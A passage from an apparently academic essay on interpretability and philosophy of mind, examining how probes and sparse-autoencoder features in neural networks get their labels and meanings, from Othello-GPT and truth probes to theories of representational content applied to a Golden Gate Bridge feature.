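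This also explains why linear probes for colour failed. If the network stores $r$ along some direction, a black disc gives 1 on half the turns and $-1$ on the other half, so that direction alone carries no information about colour. A probe has to multiply $r$ by $m$ to recover colour, since $s = r \cdot m$. No weighted sum of $r$ and $m$ gives this product, because it is the XNOR gate again with $-1$ in place of 0. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, so Li and colleagues' non-linear probe probably carried out the last step of the computation itself.

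We can check this explanation against the probes' accuracy. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right on 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or about 76%. The linear probes for colour scored 75% in one study and up to 80% in the other.

Both groups also intervened on the network's activations. Li and colleagues altered them until their probe classified one square differently, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer and got 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72.

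These low error rates don't by themselves favour either set of labels. Turning a black disc white on black's turn is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours", so the same moves become legal under either description. But Nanda and colleagues used one fixed direction throughout, which favours the relative labels. If that direction had meant "black", adding it on white's turns would have changed the disc the wrong way and caused frequent errors, assuming that their 1,000 test positions included turns of both players. They also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves from turn to turn.

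The relative labels are obvious in hindsight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that working out the legal moves requires knowing only which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" when choosing what to probe for.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and claims more direct evidence that they learn the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) used networks trained on more than one variant of the game, so a direction could mean either "mine in classic Othello" or "mine in whichever game is in progress". Its results favour the second, broader label, because directions found for one game changed the network's moves in another nearly as well as that game's own directions did, even when the two were only moderately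 similar.

### Truth and what goes with it

The choice of label has higher stakes when the label is "true". A probe that could read from a model's activations whether the model's own statement was true would be close to a lie detector. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find one without telling the probe which statements are true. They wrote each question in two versions, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". They then trained a probe $p$ so that its outputs on the two versions would behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation, by making this sum small:

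$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The left-hand term is zero if the two outputs add up to 1. The right-hand term penalises a probe that outputs an uninformative 0.5 for every input.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many properties other than truth also satisfy this objective. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a bridge, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Let the probe output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The left-hand term is then $(h - h)^2 = 0$, and the right-hand term is also 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0. A probe that detects mentions of a bridge therefore gets a perfect score, whatever the correct answers to the questions are.

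The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words, "banana" or "shed", to each prompt, the method tended to find a probe for the added word. When they added a fictional character's opinion, it tended to find a probe for that opinion.

Training a probe on statements labelled true or false rules out some rival labels for the feature it finds, but not all. In 2023, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes trained this way and found that they often failed on the negations of statements like those in the training set. They also worried that even a probe that generalised well might track something that merely correlates with truth, such as being widely believed. This is a serious rival for a system trained on text, because people's beliefs affect what they write at least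 as directly as the truth does.

To separate these labels we need statements on which they disagree:

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes |
| Paris is the capital of Italy | no | no |
| Bats are blind | no | yes |
| Bats can see | yes | often not |

A training set of statements like the first two can't distinguish the rival labels, no matter how large it is. The last two statements settle which label is right, provided that the belief is widespread in the text the model learned from.

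Even before looking for such statements, we can ask how much of a probe's score the wording alone would produce. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two others. The floor is the best score anyone could get from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score from the whole input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

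In one of Garg's tests, a transformer has to estimate an average effect from several studies, which requires working out how much the studies really differ. A probe for the overall precision of the evidence recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling ($0.63/0.81$) on familiar data and 82% ($0.31/0.38$) on data with a higher proportion of sampling noise. Its raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but this need not mean that the representation had deteriorated, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09.

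Garg compared four well-known probing results, about geography, Othello boards, truth and user demographics, with a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. A score well above the baseline rules out the surface properties used to compute it, but not a label like "widely believed", because a model may also have to infer what is widely believed.

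### Features for words and features for ideas

Labels for SAE features face the same difficulty, usually because a topic or an activity has its own vocabulary. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features of Llama 3.1 8B that another language model had labelled. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved as its label suggests. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and when the researchers amplified the feature, the model gave its favourite drink as coffee instead of a margarita.

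Another feature, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee". It fired on "coffee shop", but also on "coffin". That alone doesn't refute the label, since a coffee feature might occasionally fire by mistake. The researchers then gave the model the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Normally the model continued with "coffin". When they turned the feature strongly down, it used other words instead, such as "casket".

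Suppose a feature fires on both "coffee" and "coffin". If it represents coffee and fires on "coffin" by mistake, changing its activation should have little effect on whether the model writes "coffin" or "casket". If it represents the letters "coff", the change should affect that choice but not the funeral topic. Testing both what activates the feature and what changes when it is altered therefore makes a much stronger case for a label than either test would alone. These tests don't show that "coff" is exactly right, because the label "coffee or coffin" predicts the same results so far. The next test might be whether the feature fires on "coffers", which only the "coff" label predicts.

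Ronge and colleagues found other labels with similar faults. A feature labelled as about Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. They present these as examples rather than a representative sample, so we can't infer how many labels are wrong. The errors may also come from the automatic labelling, in which case the feature could be interpretable under another label.

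In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined a more ambitious label, "reasoning", and far more features. Several groups had found "reasoning features" by comparing a model's activity on worked solutions with its activity on other text. But worked solutions also contain many words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that responds only to these words would pass the comparison.

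Their explanation of why an SAE might pick out such words starts with the penalty on activity. Suppose an activation consists of a cue, such as "wait", of size 1 along one direction, plus the rest of the reasoning, also of total size about 1 but spread over 100 other directions. The typical size along each of these is 0.1. If the SAE has an entry for every direction, it minimises $(h_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda |z_i|$ separately for each, where $h_i$ is the true amount and $z_i$ is the entry's activity. The best $z_i$ is $h_i$ moved $\lambda/2$ closer to zero, or zero if $|h_i|$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue's entry has activity 0.8, while about 95 of the other 100 entries are zero, so the SAE discards most of the reasoning even though the activation contained about as much of it as of the cue.

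To test real features, the researchers took the 100 that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words that activate each feature most strongly, sometimes with their usual context, into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, and between 23% and 66% showed a large effect. These figures somewhat inflate the support for the rival label, because the researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result.

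That left features that didn't respond to inserted words. The researchers took up to 20 per combination, 248 in total, and had the language model Gemini 3 Pro guess what pattern each one detected. The model then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased passages of reasoning to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. Text without reasoning counted against the label if the feature's activity rose above half its maximum on the original passages. A paraphrase counted against the label if the activity stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

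This is strong evidence that the original comparisons did not justify the label, but weaker evidence about what the features mean. The procedure allowed up to ten rounds of searching for counterexamples, so it would help to know how often a feature that does represent coffee would pass the same test. A feature could also represent reasoning and activate on "wait" because the word is evidence of reasoning, in which case inserting it into a recipe would produce a false positive. To rule this out, we would have to look at how the rest of the network uses the feature.

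The steering experiment does little to settle that. Turning up three of the features left one score on a mathematics test unchanged and lowered the other two. It lowered all three scores on a science test, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. But strong steering in almost any direction might lower scores similarly. Ma and colleagues also point out that their results don't rule out reasoning spread over many features.

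Labelling a feature can include a search for counterexamples. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and proposed testing them on sentences similar to those that activate the feature. Random sentences are a poor test of "coffee" against "coff", because hardly any of them contain a word like "coffin", which fits only the second label. Both labels correctly predict that the feature will be inactive on nearly all of them, so both score almost perfectly. The method also divides an explanation into components, since one feature may respond to several things, and revises it repeatedly by searching through a tree of alternatives. This improved the explanations, and the closer test sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

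### When an experiment can separate two labels

All of these cases follow one rule: an experiment can separate two labels only if they predict different results for it. We can state this using Bayes' theorem. Let $A$ and $B$ be the labels and $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ the results of independent tests. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n)}{P(B \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(e_1 \mid A)}{P(e_1 \mid B)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P(e_n \mid A)}{P(e_n \mid B)}$$

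Each text about coffee multiplies the odds between the labels "coffee" and "coff" by about 1, because both predict that the feature will fire. Testing more of these texts therefore doesn't help tell the labels apart. But suppose a coffee feature would mistakenly fire on "coffin" 1% of the time, and a "coff" feature would fire on it 95% of the time. Then seeing the feature fire on "coffin" once multiplies the odds in favour of "coff" by 95.

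We can make the predictions differ either by shifting the inputs, so that two things that usually occur together occur apart, or by changing the feature and measuring the effect later in the network. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied both in a controlled setting. They generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and made pairs of these properties increasingly correlated, for example by making the sentences about science mostly positive. Most methods did worse once the correlation exceeded 0.5, although in theory a couple of examples in which the properties occur apart are enough to separate them. Mueller and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can separate two concepts that always occur together.

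They also found that the two kinds of test can disagree. Most SAE features correlated with only one property, but steering with the same features generally affected several. A label that has passed every test that shifts the inputs may therefore still be wrong about what the feature does.

The rule also helps interpret the feature that fires on faults in program code, which might mean "there is a bug here" or "an error message comes next". We can test it on a bug in a printed textbook listing, where no error message follows, and on a correct program that stops with an error message because the disk is full. If the feature fires on the first and not on the second, it is unlikely to mean "an error message comes next".

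Sometimes no input can separate two labels. The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, so "this disc is mine" and "the moves so far are of a kind that makes this disc mine" agree on every legal game. But Li and colleagues altered the network's activations to match boards that no legal game can reach, and its predicted moves still fitted the altered board, with 0.06 errors on average. This is hard to explain if each square's state is about the moves, because on an unreachable board those states would contradict one another.

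### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Interventions don't rule out every rival label either. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead mean "undetached rabbit part", because whenever one is present, the other is too. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

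The linguist could point first at the ear and then at the foot, and ask whether it is the same one. It is the same rabbit but not the same part, so a "yes" seems to rule out the part translation. But to ask the question, the linguist must already have translated the word for "same", and that word might mean "belongs to the same animal as". If it does, the part translation also fits a "yes".

We can do the same to a network. Suppose it has a feature labelled "rabbit", answers questions about how many rabbits are in a picture, and changes its answer about legs when we swap "rabbit" for "bird":

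| What the network does | Usual reading | Reading in terms of parts |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active | A rabbit is present | An undetached rabbit part is present |
| It answers "two" | There are two rabbits | The parts come from two animals |
| It matches an ear to a foot | They are the same rabbit | They belong to the same animal |
| After the swap, it answers "two legs" instead of "four" | Birds have two legs | Bird parts belong to animals with two legs |

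Changing the inputs cannot show whether a feature represents rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, because no picture contains a rabbit without its parts. Intervening on the feature doesn't help either, because every downstream change can be described under either reading. As in the permutation argument, the alternative reading works only if we reinterpret other states too. But the permutation argument allows any referents at all, while undetached rabbit parts are always exactly where the rabbit is.

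Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the alternatives are harder to defend when words combine. A brown rabbit with a white tail has a white part, but nobody would call it a white rabbit. If "rabbit" means "rabbit part", then "white" has to mean "belonging to a white animal" when combined with "rabbit", even though it has its ordinary meaning when applied to snow and paper. The same is true of a network that uses one "white" state for both rabbits and snow. This added complexity is a decent reason to reject the part reading, but no experiment has contradicted its predictions.

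Experiments can resolve most of the trouble researchers have with labels. This was true of all the mistaken labels in this section, but that alone proves little, because nobody could have reported a mistake that no experiment reveals. A better reason to believe it is that people mostly use labels to predict what a model will do. Someone who monitors a model with a "deception" feature needs to know whether it fires when the model misleads its user or only when a character in a story tells a lie. A few well-chosen conversations could show which. If two labels lead to the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, choosing the wrong one will never lead to a wrong prediction.

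Sometimes an experiment that could tell two labels apart in principle can't be run in practice. The labels "true" and "what well-informed people believe" lead to different predictions only about statements on which well-informed people are wrong, and researchers can't say in advance which statements those are. They can get around this where answers are hard to find but easy to check, for example by asking for the factors of a large number. Fewer questions in history and medicine are like this, and a truth probe would be most useful for answers that nobody can check independently.

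## Can training history or links to the world fix what a feature means?

A photograph of an identical twin looks just as much like the other twin, but it shows only the one who stood in front of the camera. We can't tell which twin that was by studying the print. Goldstein and Levinstein use this case in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) to explain the appeal of theories on which what a state represents depends on its causes.

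A feature's meaning might also depend on something outside the network, such as where the network's training text came from or what the training rewarded. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a test case. Researchers know roughly what makes it fire and what happens when they amplify it, but it could still be about the bridge, words for the bridge, or famous sights in general.

### Causes and information

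In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it. On his definition, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if, under suitable background conditions,

$$P(p \mid s) = 1$$

Smoke, for example, carries the information that something is burning. A state can't carry false information in this sense, so Dretske explained error by appeal to a learning period. On his account, a state represents that $p$ if it carried the information that $p$ at the end of that period, even if it later occurs when $p$ is false. Weak activity in the bridge feature probably never met this condition, because it would have occurred with other landmarks during training too, though activity above a high threshold might come close.

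The feature's strong activity carries information about the topic of a text or picture. It carries none about whether the bridge exists, because the bridge exists whatever the model is reading, which leaves no uncertainty for the feature to remove. In the formula for mutual information, $H(Z)$ is 0, so $I(Z; h)$ is also 0. Strong activity doesn't show that the bridge is nearby either. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, regards this as a significant hurdle for informational theories, since people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary.

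A defender can reply that the feature works like a name. A name doesn't have to indicate that its bearer is present, and it may be enough that the bearer is the source of what we know under that name. Goldstein and Levinstein describe such a chain, in which cats cause people to write about cats and that writing shapes a model's activations. The bridge also has a shorter causal route into Claude 3 Sonnet, through photographs.

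But every causal chain has several links. When someone sees a dog, the reflected light and the image on the retina also cause the brain activity. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask why the activity should represent the dog and not the light or the retinal image. For the bridge feature, the chain runs from the bridge to a writer, to a text, and then to the tokens that the model receives. Some theories allow even more candidates for what is represented. Dennis Stampe pointed out that a barometer can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both.

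Jerry Fodor's theory was meant to solve the disjunction problem, in which a state that fires on horses and on cows at night seems to mean "horse or cow at night". He held that the wrong causes trigger the state only because the right one does. For example, a mule painted to look like a zebra can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras make people think it. Zebras would still make people think "zebra" if painted mules never fooled anyone. Because the dependence goes only one way, the concept means zebra on this theory.

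On this view, the bridge feature's weak response to other landmarks is an error if it depends on the feature's response to the bridge, but not the other way round. It may not depend on it, because the weak response could come from a general sensitivity to San Francisco that would remain if the response to the bridge disappeared. Researchers could test this by altering the weights to remove one response and then checking the other, but the result would depend on which of many possible alterations they made.

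Fodor's rule has the awkward result of favouring texts and pictures of the bridge over the bridge itself as what the feature means, because the dependence in the causal chain again goes only one way. If the texts and pictures didn't activate the feature, the bridge wouldn't either, since it has no other route into the network. But the texts and pictures would still activate the feature in the trained model even if the bridge had never existed and they had all been invented.

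The best reply is that no particular kind of text or picture has this privileged position. The feature fires on English, Greek and Korean text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on photographs of it, and it would keep responding to the others if it stopped responding to one. This counts against the view that the feature means "the words 'Golden Gate Bridge'", but it doesn't rule out "a text or picture about the bridge", which covers all the same examples.

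### Training as selection

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea developed in different versions, hold that a state's function determines its content. A state has the function of responding to something if doing so in the past explains why the state exists now. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog with a neural state that flies cause and bees sometimes cause too. If the frog has this state because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, the state means "fly" and is wrong when a bee causes it. This conclusion doesn't depend on "fly" being a neater description than "fly or bee".

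Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection similar to natural selection. Weights that reduce a model's errors tend to persist, as do traits that help an animal reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while training adjusts the weights directly towards lower error, because both processes give the system a goal it can reach or miss.

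Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add a complication that the frog example doesn't have. Training selected the network's weights for predicting text, but the SAE's own training produced the bridge entry because that entry helped to reconstruct activations. The entry has a function in the network only if the network itself uses the entry's direction.

Even in animals, selection leaves more than one candidate for the content. Neander thought that a similar state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects, since those are what it evolved to respond to. On Shea's approach, the frog's state concerns flies or food, because frogs would not have kept the habit of snapping at dark specks if the specks had not usually been nutritious. We can draw up the same candidates for the bridge feature:

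| | Frog | Bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the state | A small dark moving thing | Certain words and images |
| What usually lies behind it | A fly | The bridge |
| What selection depended on | Food | A correct prediction of the next token |

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they first circulated in 2023, argue that training can give some states of a language model contents like the one in the middle row. They require two things of a state that represents something in the world:

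1. It carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system.

They think language models can meet the first condition through text. People also depend on books and testimony for some of what they know, such as facts about quarks and ancient cities. For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When developers reward accurate answers, the model's success depends on facts about the world. States that help the model give true answers persist because of the information they carry, and so acquire the function of carrying it.

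The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet probably formed while the model was learning to predict text, before it was fine-tuned as an assistant. The feature could still have acquired a new function during fine-tuning if it helped the model answer questions about San Francisco correctly. Feathers, similarly, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they acquired the function of helping birds to fly. But if the feature was never used during fine-tuning, it survived only because nothing disturbed it, and fine-tuning didn't select it for anything.

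According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, even a model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels, unless training selected its states for what they indicate about the world. They also suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training is so unlike human learning. If so, the feature's history might give it a definite meaning other than "Golden Gate Bridge".

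One objection is that engineers also tune ordinary controllers, the simple devices that keep a machine at a set speed or temperature, until their internal states guide them successfully. A teleosemanticist could accept that a temperature controller represents temperature in a minimal sense, but it would still be far from having the concept of temperature, which a thinker must be able to use in many different thoughts.

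### Is fine-tuning enough?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks fine-tuning is too minor to make the difference between having content and having none. GPT-3 was impressive before it was fine-tuned, and such performance is why people ask whether language models mean anything. But the performance that prompts the question doesn't have to settle it. A minor step could still make the difference, just as a printed banknote becomes money only when it is issued, even though issuing it takes much less work than printing it.

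A greater difficulty is that developers usually can't reward truth directly. Williams describes a common procedure in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the fine-tuning. The reward therefore depends on what people believe and on how well the second network predicts their preferences. The bridge opened in 1937, but if most raters thought it opened in 1935, training would favour the wrong answer. This is the same problem as with the causal chain, with raters in place of writers.

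The raters don't have to be infallible, just as not every dark speck has to be a fly. The teleosemantic argument requires only that true answers earned the reward often enough to explain why the state survived training. This is plausible for well-known facts about a famous bridge, but less so for subjects on which the raters knew little and preferred whatever sounded confident.

### Facts about text

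The rival reading of the feature is that it represents nothing beyond text. Before fine-tuning, training makes the following quantity small, on average over a vast number of texts:

$$L = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the token that actually came next. The formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a model does just as well by accurately continuing a false sentence as a true one.

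Williams illustrates this with a model that gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is now a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams concludes that we need to know a model's training history to decide which task it has, and that training on text alone gives it only the task of prediction.

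Grindrod also argues for the rival reading by imagining a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. A model trained on enough of it would presumably learn to predict it well, so learning to predict text can't by itself give a model the function of representing the world. But this argument shows only that such training could succeed without the model representing the world. The patterns in actual texts depend partly on the things people write about, and keeping track of those things may be the easiest way to predict the texts.

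Suppose someone in San Francisco writes one word each hour, either "grey" or "bright". Fog covers the city all day on half the days. On foggy days she writes "grey" 80% of the time, and on clear days 20%. If her first word is "grey", the probability $q$ that the day is foggy rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The best estimate that her next word will be "grey" is then

$$0.8q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

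The ideal predictor tracks $q$, which looks like a belief about the fog. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Shai and colleagues found something similar in 2024, when they trained transformers on sequences from sources with hidden states. The networks' activations encoded the probabilities of those states, even when the probabilities formed a fractal pattern.

This supports the claim that prediction can lead a network to track hidden causes, but it doesn't exclude the rival reading. The probability that the next word will be "grey" is $0.2 + 0.6q$, so anyone who knows it can work out $q$. We could therefore say that the state represents either the chance of fog or the chance of a word. Shai and colleagues also found information about tokens beyond the next one, but this doesn't exclude the rival reading either, because it is still information about tokens.

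A network might predict text by representing what the text is about, just as a state in a frog helps it reproduce by indicating where flies are. One objection is that training selects the network's state for predicting words, which suggests that it represents the words. If the writer's words kept the same pattern without any fog, the state would be just as useful to a predictor, and if the fog continued but stopped affecting what she wrote, the state would be useless. But the same reasoning would rule out most of the contents we attribute to animals' mental states. Natural selection depends on reproduction, and a state that helped a frog reproduce without catching any flies would survive just as well. We don't conclude from this that the frog's state is about reproduction.

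Coelho Mollo and Millière make this claim only tentatively for models trained on text alone, and they find it most plausible in domains with strict formal rules, such as board games. The usual example is Othello-GPT, which has internal states corresponding to the squares of the board. Even there, it isn't obvious what the states would be about, because Li and colleagues trained the network on random games generated by a computer. No physical board was involved, so at most the states tracked a board in another program's memory.

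### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a man. This Swampman would speak and act just like the man, but he would have no evolutionary or personal history. On classical teleosemantic theories, his states would therefore mean nothing.

The corresponding case for a language model is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers would find the same bridge feature in it, with the same activating examples and the same response to steering, yet the feature would have no content. (This doesn't apply to an ordinary copy of the weights, because the training of the original explains why the copy has the numbers it does.)

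Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts this result for a new Swampman. But once Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into successful habits, his states can acquire content. This answer is harder to apply to a model whose weights no longer change. Shea's theory does allow states to acquire content in other ways, including by helping the system they belong to survive. If people kept the accidental model running because it gave accurate answers about the bridge, its feature might come to mean the bridge. Millière and Buckner also mention the view that designers' intentions can give the states of artificial systems their functions.

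An object can acquire a function without changing physically. A stone that happens to be a good shape for driving nails becomes a hammer when somebody keeps it for that purpose. Similarly, a feature could acquire meaning without any change in the network.

### Maps inside the model

Structural theories base content on a match between relations within a representation and relations among the things it represents. A street map represents a city because the distances between its marks correspond to distances between places. Williams applies this idea to language models but accepts that a match isn't sufficient, because matches are too easy to find, as Newman's objection shows. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many reported similarities between the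 internal structures of different models disappeared.

Williams says that a match counts as representation only if the system exploits it. This requires that later processing respond to the relations among the internal states, and that the system's success at its task depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world. The first requirement excludes a case that Shea invented, in which slight differences in colour between a person's neurons happen to match relations among things around that person, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The second excludes distances between a frog's neural states that happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, because the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog gets fed.

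A single feature is too simple to match a structure, so we have to consider the bridge along with other places. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that they could read the latitude and longitude of cities and landmarks from directions in a model's activations. These directions might form a map that includes the bridge, or they might only reflect people's tendency to mention nearby places together. In the second case, the model exploits a match with patterns in text, and the match with geography is a side effect.

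Some evidence suggests that models respond to relations among their states. Merullo and colleagues found that models turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a certain vector to the activations. When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing other countries, the model often produced the capital, such as "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

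Researchers have tested the second requirement less directly. In 2023 Chen and colleagues moved activations for cities towards or away from the positions that a probe associated with their true coordinates. Moving them away made two models much worse at naming the cities' countries, while moving them closer helped only slightly. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare this map with one based on how often the cities' names occur together. Williams adds that they scored the answers by geography, although these models had been trained only to predict text.

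To separate the two maps, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit geography more closely, separately adjusting them to fit patterns in text, and seeing which helps more. This requires cases where the maps disagree, which are common enough. People probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. For the Golden Gate Bridge, we could compare Fort Baker, which is almost beneath its northern end, with Fisherman's Wharf, which is much further away but may be mentioned with the bridge more often.

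This is a good experiment, but its result depends on how we measure success. Williams measures it by the probability of the right token for a model trained only on text, and by the truth of the answers for a model that developers fine-tuned for accuracy. The same internal map could therefore count as a map of the city in one model and not in the other. The structural theory still faces the problems about training history, because it relies on that history to define success.

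### Borrowed words

Grindrod doubts that training gives a model's internal states any content, but argues that its words have meaning. When Claude writes "the Golden Gate Bridge", the phrase may refer to the bridge even if no state inside Claude does.

The argument starts from how people use names. Most people who talk about Aristotle know of him only through books and other people. Saul Kripke held that they can refer to him because a chain of speakers connects them to whoever first used the name. He added that each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as before. Language models can't meet this condition if they have no intentions. For a similar reason, Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the models' outputs mean anything.

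Grindrod looks for accounts that don't need the intention. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly and can add information about it, from its consumers, who only pick up what others say. Engineers who maintain the bridge are producers, and people who have only read about it are consumers. Evans also required an intention to take part in the practice, but Grindrod proposes dropping this requirement. Language models could then be consumers of every name they use, relying as readers do on people who have dealt with the named things directly.

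Grindrod's other account comes from Millikan, who thought that people keep reproducing words because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. A word's meaning depends on this history of reproduction, not on what its user has in mind. An ant whose trail happens to spell a word isn't reproducing the word because of its usefulness. Grindrod argues that a large language model does reproduce words for this reason, because its training makes it sensitive to the factors that lead people to use them. A program that chooses each word by considering only the previous one would capture too few of those factors.

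Koch and Pepp defend the outputs in similar ways. Koch argues, as Millière and Buckner describe, that a model's design can replace the missing intention because it ensures that the model keeps using words as people have used them. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a word's reference. On these views it is harder to explain how a model could introduce a new name, for instance for part of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters, because there is no earlier use to inherit.

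Even if all this is right about words, it doesn't settle what features mean. Nobody coined entry 31,164,353 as a name for the bridge or passed it on in conversation. A feature might inherit the meaning of the word it makes the model produce, but the bridge feature isn't tied to any one word. A part can also help produce a meaningful sentence without referring to anything itself, as the levers of a printing press do.

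Still, it may be hard to separate words from features entirely. Grindrod's version of Evans requires a consumer to store the information that belongs to the naming practice. If a model has stored the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, some of its internal states must carry that information. Grindrod can reply that carrying information isn't enough for content, but then a consumer would store information about the bridge in states that aren't about the bridge, which is a strange way to describe what a reader learns from a book.

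### Can such content have any effects?

If content depends on history or surroundings, it seems unable to affect what happens inside a network. Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, sets out this objection for the human mind:

1. What a mental state is about doesn't depend only on the thinker's intrinsic physical properties, meaning those the thinker could have whatever the surroundings were like.
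2. Only intrinsic physical properties, and properties that depend on them alone, can be causes.
3. So what a mental state is about can't be a cause.

Fodor compared the form of a mental symbol to the shape of a key. A key opens a lock because of its shape, regardless of who owns the house.

A distant planet could have an exact duplicate of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its people could have written all the same texts as we have and taken identical photographs. A model trained there could have the same weights as Claude 3 Sonnet. According to causal and teleosemantic theories, its bridge feature would be about the duplicate, but steering with that feature would produce the same words as steering Claude does. An intervention sets activations to certain values, which later layers then process. It therefore tests what the vehicle does, and its result would be the same whichever bridge the feature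 was about.

Figdor herself questions the second premise because it assumes that the relevant structures in the brain are all intrinsic, which she thinks we have no good scientific reason to accept. If scientists identify some neural structures partly by reference to the environment, contents that depend on those structures could be causes too. SAE features are a little like this, because the directions an SAE finds depend on the texts researchers give it. But the texts affect only how we pick out a direction. Later layers will respond to activity along that direction in the same way, whichever texts we used.

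A second reply, which goes back to Dretske, distinguishes what triggers an effect from what made the system respond to the trigger in that way. A key opens a lock because of its shape, but it has that shape because a locksmith cut it to fit that lock. Likewise, the activation explains why the model writes about the bridge now, and training explains why the network contains a state that has this effect. Content can help explain why the network contains that state even if it doesn't help explain what the model writes now.

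Content can also explain success. Suppose a visitor asks the model how to walk to the bridge, follows its directions and arrives. If we moved the model to a city with the same street names but a different layout, it would give the same directions and the visitor would get lost. Nothing inside the model would have changed, but its states would no longer match the streets. We can detect this difference by checking whether the directions work, but not by looking only at the words the model produces.

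These replies give researchers a reason to intervene on training as well. They could rewrite half of the passages about one bridge in a small model's training texts to describe a second bridge with the same name in another country. If a model trained on the changed texts forms two separate features where there was one before, the original feature was probably not just tracking the name. But no such experiment could distinguish our bridge from its duplicate on the distant planet, because the training texts would be the same word for word.

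## Does a concept attribution need a single correct content?

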